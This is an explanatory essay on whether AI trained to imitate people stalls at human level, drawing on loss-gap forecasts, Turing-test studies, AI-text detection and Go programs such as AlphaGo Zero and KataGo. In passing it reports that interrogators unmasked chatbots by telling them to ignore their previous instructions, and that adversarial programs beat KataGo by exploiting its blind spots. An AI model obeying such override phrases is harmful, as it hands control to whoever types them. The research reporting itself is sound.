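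The method assumes that a model whose output is indistinguishable from a human's is at least as competent as the human, because a judge could use any shortfall to tell them apart. Suppose a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves, on average, to tell a model's play from another grandmaster's. Nearly all games end before then, so the model must play about as well as a grandmaster, if not better.

This assumption is sound for an ideal judge but less reliable with a real one, because a defect reveals the model only if the judge can detect it. A reader who cannot follow a proof will not notice an error in its fortieth step, and would accept the output of a model that had copied only the look of a proof. The assumption therefore requires a judge competent enough to check the work.

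Barnett and Besiroglu point out that a model can have a skill without being indistinguishable from a human. For example, a program can be very good at Go and still play in a way that is easy to tell from a person's. They therefore treat their result as an upper bound on the computing power that a task requires. A model that copies scientists closely enough to fool an expert for the length of a paper can do what scientists do, but it may be possible to get the same ability with less computing power by not copying their mannerisms.

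It also affects the step from premise 2 to premise 3. Human-likeness has a maximum, which a model reaches when its gap is zero, but competence need not peak at the same point. A model that becomes more competent than its sources becomes less human-like, as the model that knew about Canberra did.

Under the Chinchilla law, closing the gap completely would take infinite computing power, and each halving of the gap takes about 90 times as much as the one before. So a pure imitator's loss falls more and more slowly, whether its training text comes from schoolchildren or Nobel laureates. A flattening loss curve alone is not evidence that a model has reached human ability.

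### The forecast and its weak points

Epoch AI, the research group behind the report, combined the method with projections of spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. It defined this as AI whose wide use would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Two crucial inputs came from an internal poll of its staff. They estimated that a model's text must pass as human over a length of between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, using the typical scientific paper as their anchor, and put the slowdown factor at about 53, with a wide margin on both sides. The forecast gave a 57 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85 per cent by 2050, with a median date of 2029. Epoch AI warned that these figures came from a simple extrapolation and were not its authors' considered view.

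Liu reached a very different conclusion from the same formula. With a slowdown factor of 10, a judge would need about 150 words to tell GPT-4's text from a human's. A scientific paper of 4,000 words is 27 times as long. Under the Chinchilla law, a model that could pass as human for that length would need two billion times GPT-4's computing power, which would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Liu concluded that the first AI to match human scientists would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT.

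The two results can differ so much because small changes in the inputs have huge effects. If judges are five times slower than Liu assumed, the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 35,000. Changing the fitted numbers has almost as large an effect. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues implies that the gap for GPT-4 is only about 0.08 nats, which an ideal judge would need 28 tokens to detect, and that the gap shrinks faster as computing power grows. Using those values in Liu's calculation, with the judge unchanged, reduces the estimate from 200 years to roughly one.

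Sempere, in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant but noted that the floor, $E$, is known only through the fit. It is whatever remains after the other four numbers in the formula are fitted to the data as closely as possible. The refit moved $E$ by 0.12 nats, almost as much as the entire gap of 0.14 nats that Liu estimated for GPT-4.

This problem remains even with better fitting. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for other versions of the formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard method's answer. They then extended each version to 300 times the largest amount of computing power in the data. Depending on the data set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic versions differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the computing power they predicted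 for a given loss. Part of the spread came from imperfect optimisation, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

There is also reason to doubt that $E$ is the entropy of language, even if the fit is right. It is the limit for one family of networks, trained in one way on one collection of text, and each network can use only a limited amount of preceding text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the loss of four small models depends on the length of that context. On ordinary web text, the loss kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Shannon had thought that the curve flattened after about 100 letters. The new measurements are compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character goes to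 zero in very long texts, although the fall is much slower than the conjecture's original form predicted. On poetry, the loss did seem to approach a plateau.

If the true floor is lower than the fitted one, models are further from human text than they appear. The Chinchilla law predicts a loss of about 1.83 nats per token for a model with GPT-4's training compute. If web text has an entropy of 0.45 bits per character, or 1.40 nats per token, the gap would be 0.43 nats, three times Liu's figure, and an ideal judge would need about five tokens. The refit shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. The formula for $T$ divides by the difference between the loss and the floor, which are nearly equal, so an error of a few per cent in the floor is enough to make the result unreliable.

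Sempere also had doubts about the judge. People who knew that they updated too slowly could correct for it, so a human judge probably also sometimes updates in the wrong direction. And a model's text might be almost perfect apart from a rare but obvious giveaway, like the malformed hands in pictures by some image generators. If a model matched people exactly except that once in 5,000 tokens, on average, it wrote something no person would, the gap would be 0.0002 nats, too small to notice in a training run. The formula says a judge would need 11,500 tokens to reach odds of 10 to 1, but a judge would be certain on reading the first such phrase, after 5,000 tokens on average.

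As of December 2026 it is too early to score the forecast. There has been no change on the scale of the industrial revolution, but the forecast gave only a 10 per cent chance of one by 2025. Models have already improved by a different route from the one in the calculation, which assumed a model that gains its skill by copying people ever more closely. The calculation gives only an upper bound, so the turn to reinforcement learning doesn't refute it, but the turn does make the gap in the loss a poorer guide to what a model can do.

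### Turing tests

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then has to say which is the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test with five-minute conversations and reported that interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives a fuller account and adds a study with longer conversations.

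The participants in the five-minute games were 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each took part in eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The analysis covered 1,023 games with a median of eight messages. Some models got a short prompt telling them to convince the interrogator that they were human and giving background such as recent news. Others got a longer prompt that also described a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine.

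| Machine witness | Picked as human by students | By Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In the third study, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games that lasted 15 minutes, three times as long as before, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. The study used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Even in these longer games, interrogators judged GPT-5, rather than the real person, to be the human at least half the time.

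A perfect copy of the human witnesses would win half its games. Jones and Bergen treat a win rate above 50 per cent as a harder test for a machine than a tie, which is right for persuasiveness, but a machine that wins more than half its games is an imperfect imitation. If interrogators choose the machine 73 per cent of the time, they are responding to some real difference between the two witnesses and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Anyone who knew about this tendency could reverse every verdict and be right 73 per cent of the time.

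The judge's formula can be used to calculate how many verdicts an observer would need to tell the machine from the person. The observer sees only the interrogators' verdicts from a series of games in which the machine always sits in the same one of two chairs. The observer knows the machine's usual win rate and wants odds of 10 to 1 about which chair it is in. This takes about five verdicts for GPT-4.5 with the persona and about 14 for GPT-4.5 with the short prompt, which won only 36 per cent of its games. The version that fooled more people was therefore easier to tell from a person. LLaMa with the persona was the hardest to tell from a person, at about 80 verdicts.

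A rate of exactly 50 per cent can occur even when each group of judges can tell the model from a person, because opposite errors can cancel out in the average. LLaMa's 56 per cent combines 45 per cent among students with 65 per cent among Prolific workers, so the students leaned slightly towards the person and the Prolific workers clearly towards the machine.

The interrogators' focus helps to explain the results. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo or a casual turn of phrase. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because the training data contain so much writing about experiences such as being in love. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense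 or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this, and those who did may already have been better judges.

These conversations are some evidence that a model can pass for a person in casual chat, but little evidence that it thinks at a human level, because the interrogators rarely checked for that. Being indistinguishable from a human to such interrogators does not imply much competence.

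### Assistants and detectors

The large effect of the persona prompt shows how far the models were from human conversation by default. With only the short prompt, which told them to pass as human, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o beat ELIZA by a statistically significant margin in either group of participants. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says that it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from people, but someone still has to prompt them.

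A chatbot's text can be distinguished from a human's partly because developers do not want it to imitate people. Training after the base model moves probability away from human frequencies and towards replies that score higher. Hardly any rater prefers a reply that gives the wrong capital of Australia, one that trails off halfway through, or "no idea, sorry" to a question the model could have answered. As training removes such replies, the model becomes more useful and its text diverges further from human text.

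Jones and Bergen's interrogators noticed the results of chat training. Their verdicts were most accurate when they cited how directly a witness dealt with questions, or a witness's ignorance of something any AI would know. To pass as human, a chatbot has to hide what it knows. But the study did not test the same model before and after chat training, so its win rates cannot separate the effect of that training from other causes.

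Even a base model with perfect probabilities would become detectable if its developers changed the temperature. Suppose a model has learned exactly how people finish "She made a cup of": 60 per cent "tea", 30 per cent "coffee" and 10 per cent "cocoa". At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares these probabilities and rescales them to 78, 20 and 2 per cent. Any one completion looks natural, but over many choices the model picks the most common word too often. Each choice provides an average of about 0.09 nats of evidence, so an ideal judge needs about 25 such choices to detect the model.

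Software can keep that kind of tally over thousands of words, which a human reader does not do. One simple method is to measure how predictable the text is to a language model, on the assumption that people are less predictable than a model that favours its own most likely words. Scheibner and colleagues found a mismatch that a program might exploit in this way. Three of their four models were about as uncertain as they should have been when predicting human text, but the fourth, Alibaba's Qwen3, was systematically too confident. If Qwen3's own writing is as predictable as the model estimates human writing to be, then human writing will be less predictable to it than its own.

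Such a program still falls short of the ideal judge. Nobody knows the true probabilities for human text, so the program has to estimate them from examples, and a new prompt can change the model's probabilities, as the persona did. A detector that works on a chatbot's default essays may therefore fail when the same chatbot is told to write like a bored teenager.

In the five-minute chats, neither judges' knowledge of language models nor how often they used chatbots consistently predicted their accuracy across both groups. This is weak evidence about readers who train for the task. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which such readers would uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 per cent sure of its source. They would be rewarded for being quick and for being right about as often as they expected. If they practised enough on known models, the experiment would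 measure the slowdown factor directly.

In October 2026, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems in six tasks, three of them in language (captioning images, associating words and holding conversations). They then ran 72,191 tests on the responses with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges, and report that the gap between people and machines is narrowing. Using both kinds of judge is an improvement on most Turing tests, because a program can detect a statistical signature in a response that satisfies human readers.

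### Which human, which judge, what length

A claim that model text is indistinguishable from human text leaves out three things that determine its meaning. One is whose writing the model is compared with. A base model learns from professors, schoolchildren and spammers, and its loss is an average over all of them. It could reduce its overall gap by getting better at imitating spam without getting better at imitating scientific papers. The floor also varies with the type of text. Scheibner and colleagues found that poems carry clearly more information per character than web pages or encyclopedia articles.

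The height of any ceiling also depends on which humans the model is compared with. GPT-4.5 competed with students and paid volunteers in casual conversation, so a tie would show that it can converse as they do. A ceiling at that level would severely restrict AI, but one at the level of the best expert in each field would hardly restrict it for most purposes.

The result also depends on the judge. Each of the six machines in the table fooled the students less often than it fooled the Prolific workers, and Jones and Bergen found that the students did better with nearly every line of questioning. An expert with software and unlimited time would be even harder to fool. Premise 2 is strictly true only for the ideal judge, who can use any difference, and a model must reproduce human mistakes at the human rate only against that judge.

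A model is easier to detect in a longer text because the evidence adds up. Epoch AI put the average scientific paper at about 5,600 tokens. With a gap of 0.14 nats and a judge ten times slower than ideal, a model would go undetected for only about 165 tokens, even if every paragraph looked fine by itself. A paper also reports work that took months, and a competent judge could repeat the experiment. An invented result would then expose the model, as would a correct result that no scientist of the time could have reached.

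## How far can skill at Go rise above human play?

A Go program is scored on the result of the game, so it isn't penalized for playing in a way that no expert would mistake for a person's. Premise 4 holds that skill measured this way has no limit near human level. Programs have surpassed the best human players, but Go is a finite game with a best possible way to play, so skill at it does have a limit. The argument depends on how far that limit is above human play.

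### Imitation against self-play

AlphaGo's developers began with imitation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that learned to predict the next move from 30 million positions on KGS, an online Go server. In games it had not seen, it picked the human player's move 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier result from another research group.

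The researchers then copied this network and trained the copy by reinforcement learning, in games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original. Both networks had the same design and neither looked ahead, so the difference came from the further training. The copy also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program of good amateur strength that simulated 100,000 continuations before every move. An earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi.

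Imitation remained useful when the researchers added a search that looks ahead, because the imitation network was better than the stronger network at suggesting moves for the search to examine. They presumed that people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 therefore used the imitation network to suggest moves, and judged positions partly with a network trained on self-play.

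Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, starting it from random play and giving it only the rules (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). For comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict human moves from the KGS games, then tested both on games between professionals.

| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
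|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 3 days on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 days of self-play | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% | 0.180 |

A network that gave both players even odds in every game would have an error of 0.25 in the last column. AlphaGo Zero predicted professionals' moves less accurately than the imitator did, but it predicted the winners of their games more accurately.

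AlphaGo Zero also became a much stronger player than the network trained to imitate human games. The imitator was ahead early in training, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero outperformed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. However, the imitator learned from amateur games on KGS. A network trained only on top professionals' games might have played better, if there were enough of those games to learn from.

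After 40 days and 29 million games of self-play, the larger AlphaGo Zero network beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. Master used the same learning algorithm but was first trained on human games, which evidently gave it no lasting advantage. It also used some hand-designed features, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human data.

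### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability $p$ for each possible move and a value $v$ between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the player to move will lose or win. Training repeats four steps.

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play to a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move on the line.
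2. The program chooses a move according to how often the simulations visited each one, and goes on until the game ends. The rules then determine the winner, $z$, which is +1 or −1.
3. The algorithm adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's shares of visits, $\pi$, and its values come closer to the actual results.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent, it takes over the production of games, and its better judgement makes the next search stronger.

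Within a simulation, the program picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result found after that move so far, $P(a)$ is the probability the network gave it, $N(a)$ is the number of visits to it, and $c$ is a constant that controls exploration. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the visits to a move mount up, so the results gradually outweigh the network's first estimate.

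Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B 10 per cent. The first simulations mostly follow A, but the positions after A turn out badly and those after B turn out well. By the end, B might have received 1,100 of the 1,600 visits. The algorithm then trains the network towards a probability of 69 per cent for B, so that it favours B in such positions before any search.

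The quantity that training reduces is, apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large,

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

The second part has the same form as a language model's loss, with the search's preferences in place of human continuations. So AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation, but it imitates a much stronger player, itself with time to search. In a tournament with five seconds a move, the fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move, and 5,185 with search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. As the network gets closer to matching the search, the search improves too, whereas human game records stay the same however well a network has learned them.

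The search can improve on the network because it has access to the rules. It can try a move, work out the resulting position, and continue to positions where the outcome is clearer. A finished game can be scored by counting alone. What the network learns about nearly finished games helps the search evaluate slightly earlier positions, and so on back towards the opening.

The results of games can show how good a move is even if people rarely or never play it. Suppose that in some position professionals play move A 90 per cent of the time and win 48 per cent of those games, and play move B 10 per cent of the time and win 56 per cent. A perfect imitator plays A and B in the same proportions and wins 48.8 per cent of its games. An algorithm trained to increase its chance of winning shifts towards B and reaches 56 per cent. If a third move that no professional has tried would win 60 per cent,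 the imitator never plays it, while self-play can discover it through search or by accident.

Human records include results, and AlphaGo's developers tried to learn from those as well. Because successive positions in a game are very similar and share one result, their network memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. They solved the problem by generating 30 million self-play games and taking a single position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. Even a much larger archive of human games would contain little about moves that people rarely or never play, whereas a program that can generate games at will can test any move.

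AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours of training, it played like a beginner who is greedy for captures. It later discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and then came to prefer variations that they had not known. Human beginners learn early about ladders, chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

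### Perfect play

A Go board has 361 points, each of which is empty, black or white, so there are at most $3^{361}$ arrangements of stones, or about $10^{172}$. The rules forbid repetition, and the games in AlphaGo Zero's training also stopped after 722 moves at the latest. Every game therefore ends, and in principle we can work out the right result of any position by reasoning backwards from the end. Write $v^*(s)$ for the result of position $s$ when both sides play perfectly, as seen by the player who is about to move. If the game is over, it is simply the result. Otherwise

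$$v^*(s) = \max_a \left[-v^*(s_a)\right]$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. In words, a position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.

Anyone can work out perfect play in noughts and crosses by hand, and the result is a draw. In Go, a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives something like $10^{360}$ sequences, far too many for any computer to check. Researchers have solved Go only on small boards and in specially structured endgames, so nobody knows what perfect play on the full board looks like. But perfect play does exist, and no program can do better than match it. Silver and Sutton's description of AlphaZero's scalability as "potentially unlimited" therefore cannot be literally true of its skill at Go.

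### Why ratings climb faster than strength

The Elo scale gives each player a number such that the difference between two numbers predicts the result. A player who is $d$ points ahead should win a share

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of the games, which is 76 per cent for a lead of 200. The size of each win is irrelevant. A program that beats its predecessor by half a point in three games out of four gains as much as one that crushes it in three out of four.

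Handicap stones give a second measure of strength in Go. The weaker player takes Black and places extra stones on the board before White's first move, and the number needed to make the game even measures the gap between the players. Each extra stone is worth about 14 points of territory. A difference of one amateur rank is roughly one stone.

One rank spans more Elo points as players get stronger, because strong players are more consistent and a small advantage decides more of their games. In a 2020 forum debate, *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, gennan and moha tried to work out how many Elo points separate the best programs from perfect play. From European tournament records, gennan estimated that one rank spans about 50 Elo points among tenth-kyu players, a modest club level, 100 among first-dan amateurs, and 200 around seventh dan, close to the top of the European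 scale. A gain of 200 Elo points is therefore worth about four handicap stones to the club player but only one to the seventh dan.

A hypothetical program goes through ten new versions, each of which wins 76 per cent of its games against the last. The first new version is 2 points of territory stronger than the original, and each later gain is four fifths of the one before. After ten versions, the program's rating has risen by 2,000, but it has gained only 8.9 points of territory, less than two thirds of a stone. Further gains in the same ratio could never bring the total above 10 points.

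The series cannot go on forever, because points come in whole numbers. The tenth gain is 0.27 points. A program that wins 76 per cent of its games by half a point and loses the rest by half a point has an average margin of 0.26 points, so much smaller gains could hardly produce that win rate.

moha used this graininess to argue that a stone can be worth only so much Elo. In an even game White receives komi, a number of points that makes up for Black's first move. With the right whole number, two perfect players always draw. Consider someone who plays perfectly in half of all games and drops one point in the other half. Against a perfect player, that person draws half the games and loses half, a score of 25 per cent, which puts the rating about 200 below perfection. The average loss is half a point of territory. If every further step of 200 down the scale costs at least as much territory,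 a whole point is worth at most 400 Elo and a stone at most 5,600. gennan applied this to Leela Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaGo Zero. Its self-play rating was 16,000, counting random play as zero. If it was one stone short of perfection, the perfect player's rating would be no higher than 21,600.

David Wu, who created the Go program KataGo and posts as lightvector, thought the bound was far too tight. Chess has only three results, a loss, a draw and a win, so the same reasoning would put all chess players within 800 points of each other. But about 1,400 points separate a decent casual player from the best humans, and programs are well above both. Advantages too small to change the result under perfect play still make the opponent more likely to go wrong, and they accumulate. Go endgames contain moves that differ in value by a quarter of a point, and four such mistakes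 add up to exactly one point. Wu still expected a finite range, but he thought the last few points of territory could each be worth much more than 400 Elo.

Self-play ratings can also exaggerate strength. moha suspected that Leela Zero's rating would keep climbing long after the program had stopped improving against other opponents. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, tested two KataGo networks with self-play ratings of about 13,489 and 7,098. Taken literally, the gap means that the weaker network would win one game in $10^{16}$. Nobody could play enough games to check that, so the figure has to be inferred from a chain of comparisons between networks of more similar strength.

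### Mistakes that remain

The best Go programs don't play perfectly, so the limit of skill at Go is higher than their current level. The simplest evidence comes from their games against themselves. Haque, Husna and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that both Black and White win some of these games. Between perfect players, the same colour would win every time, or every game would be a draw.

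Endgames allow a more direct check because, late in a game, secure stones can divide the board into small independent regions, and a solver can then calculate the right move exactly. Husna and Müller gave KataGo 22 endgame problems from a mathematical book on Go. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. The stronger network found a winning move in 58 per cent of them without search and 74 per cent with a search of 100 simulations. They also had KataGo play out easier positions of the same kind against the solver, and it kept the win in 90.8 per cent. Haque and colleagues report 109 wins and 11 losses for KataGo, while the solver won all 120 when given the winning side.

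More search did not eliminate the errors. As Husna and Müller raised the number of simulations from 100 to about 100,000, the stronger network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo did not settle on that move within 200,000 simulations. It switched between three losing moves and estimated White's chance of winning at about a third, although White had a forced win.

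These errors lose half a point in positions where half a point decides the game, and a strong program has usually secured a win by a wider margin before then. They prove that KataGo is imperfect, but not how many stones it is from perfect play. Most of that gap could lie in the opening and the middle game, which no solver can check. Guesses about its size can be wrong, as the board game awari shows. Husna and Müller recall that people thought its two best programs were almost perfect until researchers solved the game and found that the programs had been choosing a correct move in only 82 and 87 per cent of cases.

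Adversarial opponents expose much larger errors. Wang and colleagues trained programs only to beat KataGo. According to Husna and Müller, these programs won more than 99 per cent of games against KataGo without search and more than 97 per cent when it searched a little. One method exploited a simple bug that made KataGo pass when far ahead and lose at once. Another exploits KataGo's failure to detect when it is being surrounded, which is harder to fix. A perfect player could not have such a weakness. A program can be far stronger than every human in normal play and still lose to an opponent trained to exploit one of its weaknesses, so a single number cannot describe its strength.

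### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. This gave him a starting lead of about 18 points. The lead is less than the value of two stones because Black makes the first move in any game, and the first handicap stone just replaces that move.

Most observers expected Shin to lose. The Korea Times reports that many experts would have called a single win a success, and that some analysts thought he might need six stones. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*, KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals who took two stones, and had won a fair number of games at three and four. Shin had never beaten an AI of similar strength in practice with two stones, according to International Business Times Australia's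 *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. The journalist Son Min-ho reports that Shin chose two stones because he thought people could not beat AI in an even game, while three stones would have given him the advantage.

Shin lost the first game on July 17. He had planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead, but KataGo's second move was one people rarely play. Shin judged it a mistake of about one point, yet it made a month of preparation useless. KataGo overtook him in a fight on the lower side, and he resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind.

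He won the second game two days later by 4.5 points. According to the Korea JoongAng Daily, he followed a standard corner sequence of more than 50 moves without error, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. In the middle game he cut a large white group in two and won the fight that followed. On July 21 he won the third game by 11.5 points after playing quietly for territory.

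The conditions favoured Shin. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo, running on four consumer graphics cards, had at most 20 seconds for each move. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. KataGo played better than Shin even in the games it lost, since it cut his initial lead of about 18 points to 4.5 in one and 11.5 in the other.

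Three games are a small sample, but they are evidence against the most pessimistic prediction, that Shin needs six stones. If he did, two stones would have left him four short. At his level a stone is worth at least 200 Elo points, so he would have been at least 800 points behind. A player 800 points behind wins about one game in a hundred, and has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of winning two or more games out of three. The result is compatible with a smaller disadvantage. If Shin wins 30 per cent of such games in the long run, he would still win 22 per cent of three-game series. He told reporters that he could not say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently with two stones, and the result is consistent with that.

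### The old saying about three stones

Long before programs played well, Go players asked how many handicap stones a top professional would need against a perfect player, whom they called God. Bruce Wilcox, in a book quoted in *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005), wrote that most estimates put God three ranks above the top professionals. He also mentioned a professional who reportedly would not bet his life on the game without four stones. A commenter in the forum thread *How much stronger can AI be?* remembers similar numbers from Shin, who supposedly believed he was three stones from perfection and would have bet everything he had on a game with four.

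These estimates are folklore, since nobody has played a perfect player and the professionals who made them had never met anything much stronger than themselves. If the saying were true of Shin, and if two stones make him roughly KataGo's equal, KataGo would be about one stone from perfection. That is also the distance gennan assumed for Leela Zero, but both figures are guesses, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one.

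The saying also leaves out how a perfect player would choose among losing moves. With a large enough handicap, White's position is lost against correct play, so every move White can make has the same value in the formula for $v^*$. A perfect player that cares only about winning then has no reason to prefer a move that is hard to answer over one that gives up. It would need another goal, such as losing by as little as possible or finding moves that people answer badly. In *3 stones handicap against AI*, Uberdude (2019) expected that a program trained to draw typical mistakes out of professionals could give them more stones than a perfect player could. Uberdude guessed that professionals might need four stones against the perfect player ("God") and six against the trained program ("the Devil"). Shin similarly called KataGo "too perfect" because it takes no desperate risks when it is behind.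 The two-stone result may therefore understate how well a program designed for handicap games could do against him.

### Headroom

Premise 4 is easier to defend if we replace "no limit" with "headroom", the distance between the best human performance and the best possible one. In Go, headroom is finite, but nobody knows its size. KataGo's strength puts a lower bound on it of about two stones, the handicap with which Shin could just about hold his own, while the upper bound is a matter of opinion.

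The headroom above human play also shrinks as people improve. The commentator Park Jung-sang said of Shin's match that without ten years of training with AI, people would have found even a three-stone handicap difficult. If he is right, professionals have become stronger by studying Go programs, and the headroom is smaller than it was when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The programs' lead over people has not shrunk by the same amount, because the programs improved over the same years.

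The argument conflates two properties of Go, that skill can rise far above human play and that the score does not depend on human examples. Noughts and crosses has only the second. A program can learn it by self-play from the rules alone, but will stop improving at human level, because any attentive adult already plays it perfectly. Guessing the next token of human text has only the first. People get 29 per cent right and models have done far better, but human writers supply every right answer.

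A program needs both properties to surpass people by training on the score alone. The KGS imitator and AlphaGo Zero played the same game, with the same room to improve on human play. But the imitator could get the best possible score only by agreeing perfectly with human players, so a move that would have beaten them all counted as an error unless one of them had played it.

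## How an imitator can outperform the people it imitates

Premise 3 is that the measured quality of language models flattens near human level, because a perfect imitator's text is on average no better than the text it learned from. The fairest test of this premise is a model trained only to imitate, not to maximize a score. Whether such a model can outperform people depends on whether we compare it with the average person, the best person or everyone's combined knowledge.

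*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes four grades of "superhuman". A model reaches the weakest grade if its error is smaller than the average person's. Of the two middle grades, one requires it to beat the average of everyone's answers and the other requires it to beat the best single person. To reach the highest grade, it has to beat the best person on each question, such as an entomologist on a question about beetles and a hydrologist on a question about rivers.

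### Why a perfect imitator scores the average

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, put the problem in mathematical form. They imagine experts $f_1,\dots,f_k$ who respond to the same inputs, such as chess positions. An expert may respond differently on different occasions, so each $f_i$ is a set of probabilities over possible responses. Every response has a score, and $R(f)$ is the average score that $f$ earns on a set of test inputs. A model $\hat f$ learns to predict the experts' responses without ever seeing the scores. Transcendence is the case where

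$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

so that the model scores higher than the best expert it learned from.

Their first result is that perfect imitation never achieves this. If each training example comes from an expert picked at random, the lowest loss belongs to a model whose probabilities are the plain average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected score is then the average of their scores:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

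An imitator trained on three experts who score 30, 50 and 70 per cent scores 50 per cent, their average. It can match the best expert only if all the experts are equally good.

The proof allows the model unlimited data and the ability to represent any probabilities, so more text or a larger network would not help. It also assumes that the model writes at temperature 1, which means it samples from its learned probabilities without altering them. It assumes that all the experts see the same kinds of input and are equally likely to have produced any given example, and that anything in the test could have come up in training. Real language models and the people they learn from violate all of these assumptions, and some of the violations help the model.

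### Low temperature as a vote

In a chess position with one best move, five players might each find that move half the time and otherwise make a favourite mistake, different for each player. A perfect imitator of the group gives the best move a probability of 50 per cent and each mistake 10 per cent. At temperature 1, it plays the best move half the time, just as the players do. If it always chooses its most probable move, it plays the best move every time.

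Lowering the temperature doesn't change the model's training, but it brings the model's play closer to a vote among the people it learned from. The best move wins that vote if it is more popular than any single mistake. For example, if each player chose the best move 20 per cent of the time and each of five mistakes 16 per cent of the time, the best move would still win.

In a blog post also called *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) imagine a man who has never played chess sitting in an auditorium full of players rated 1000, well below average. Before each of his moves, they all shout a suggestion, and he plays the loudest one. Most of them blunder at some point in a game, but rarely all on the same move, so he plays better than any of them.

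Zhang and colleagues proved that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always choosing the most probable response would beat the best expert. At low temperature, an imitator outperforms even a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. It can also outperform a group of specialists who each know one subject and guess blindly in the others, because blind guesses are spread over all the wrong answers.

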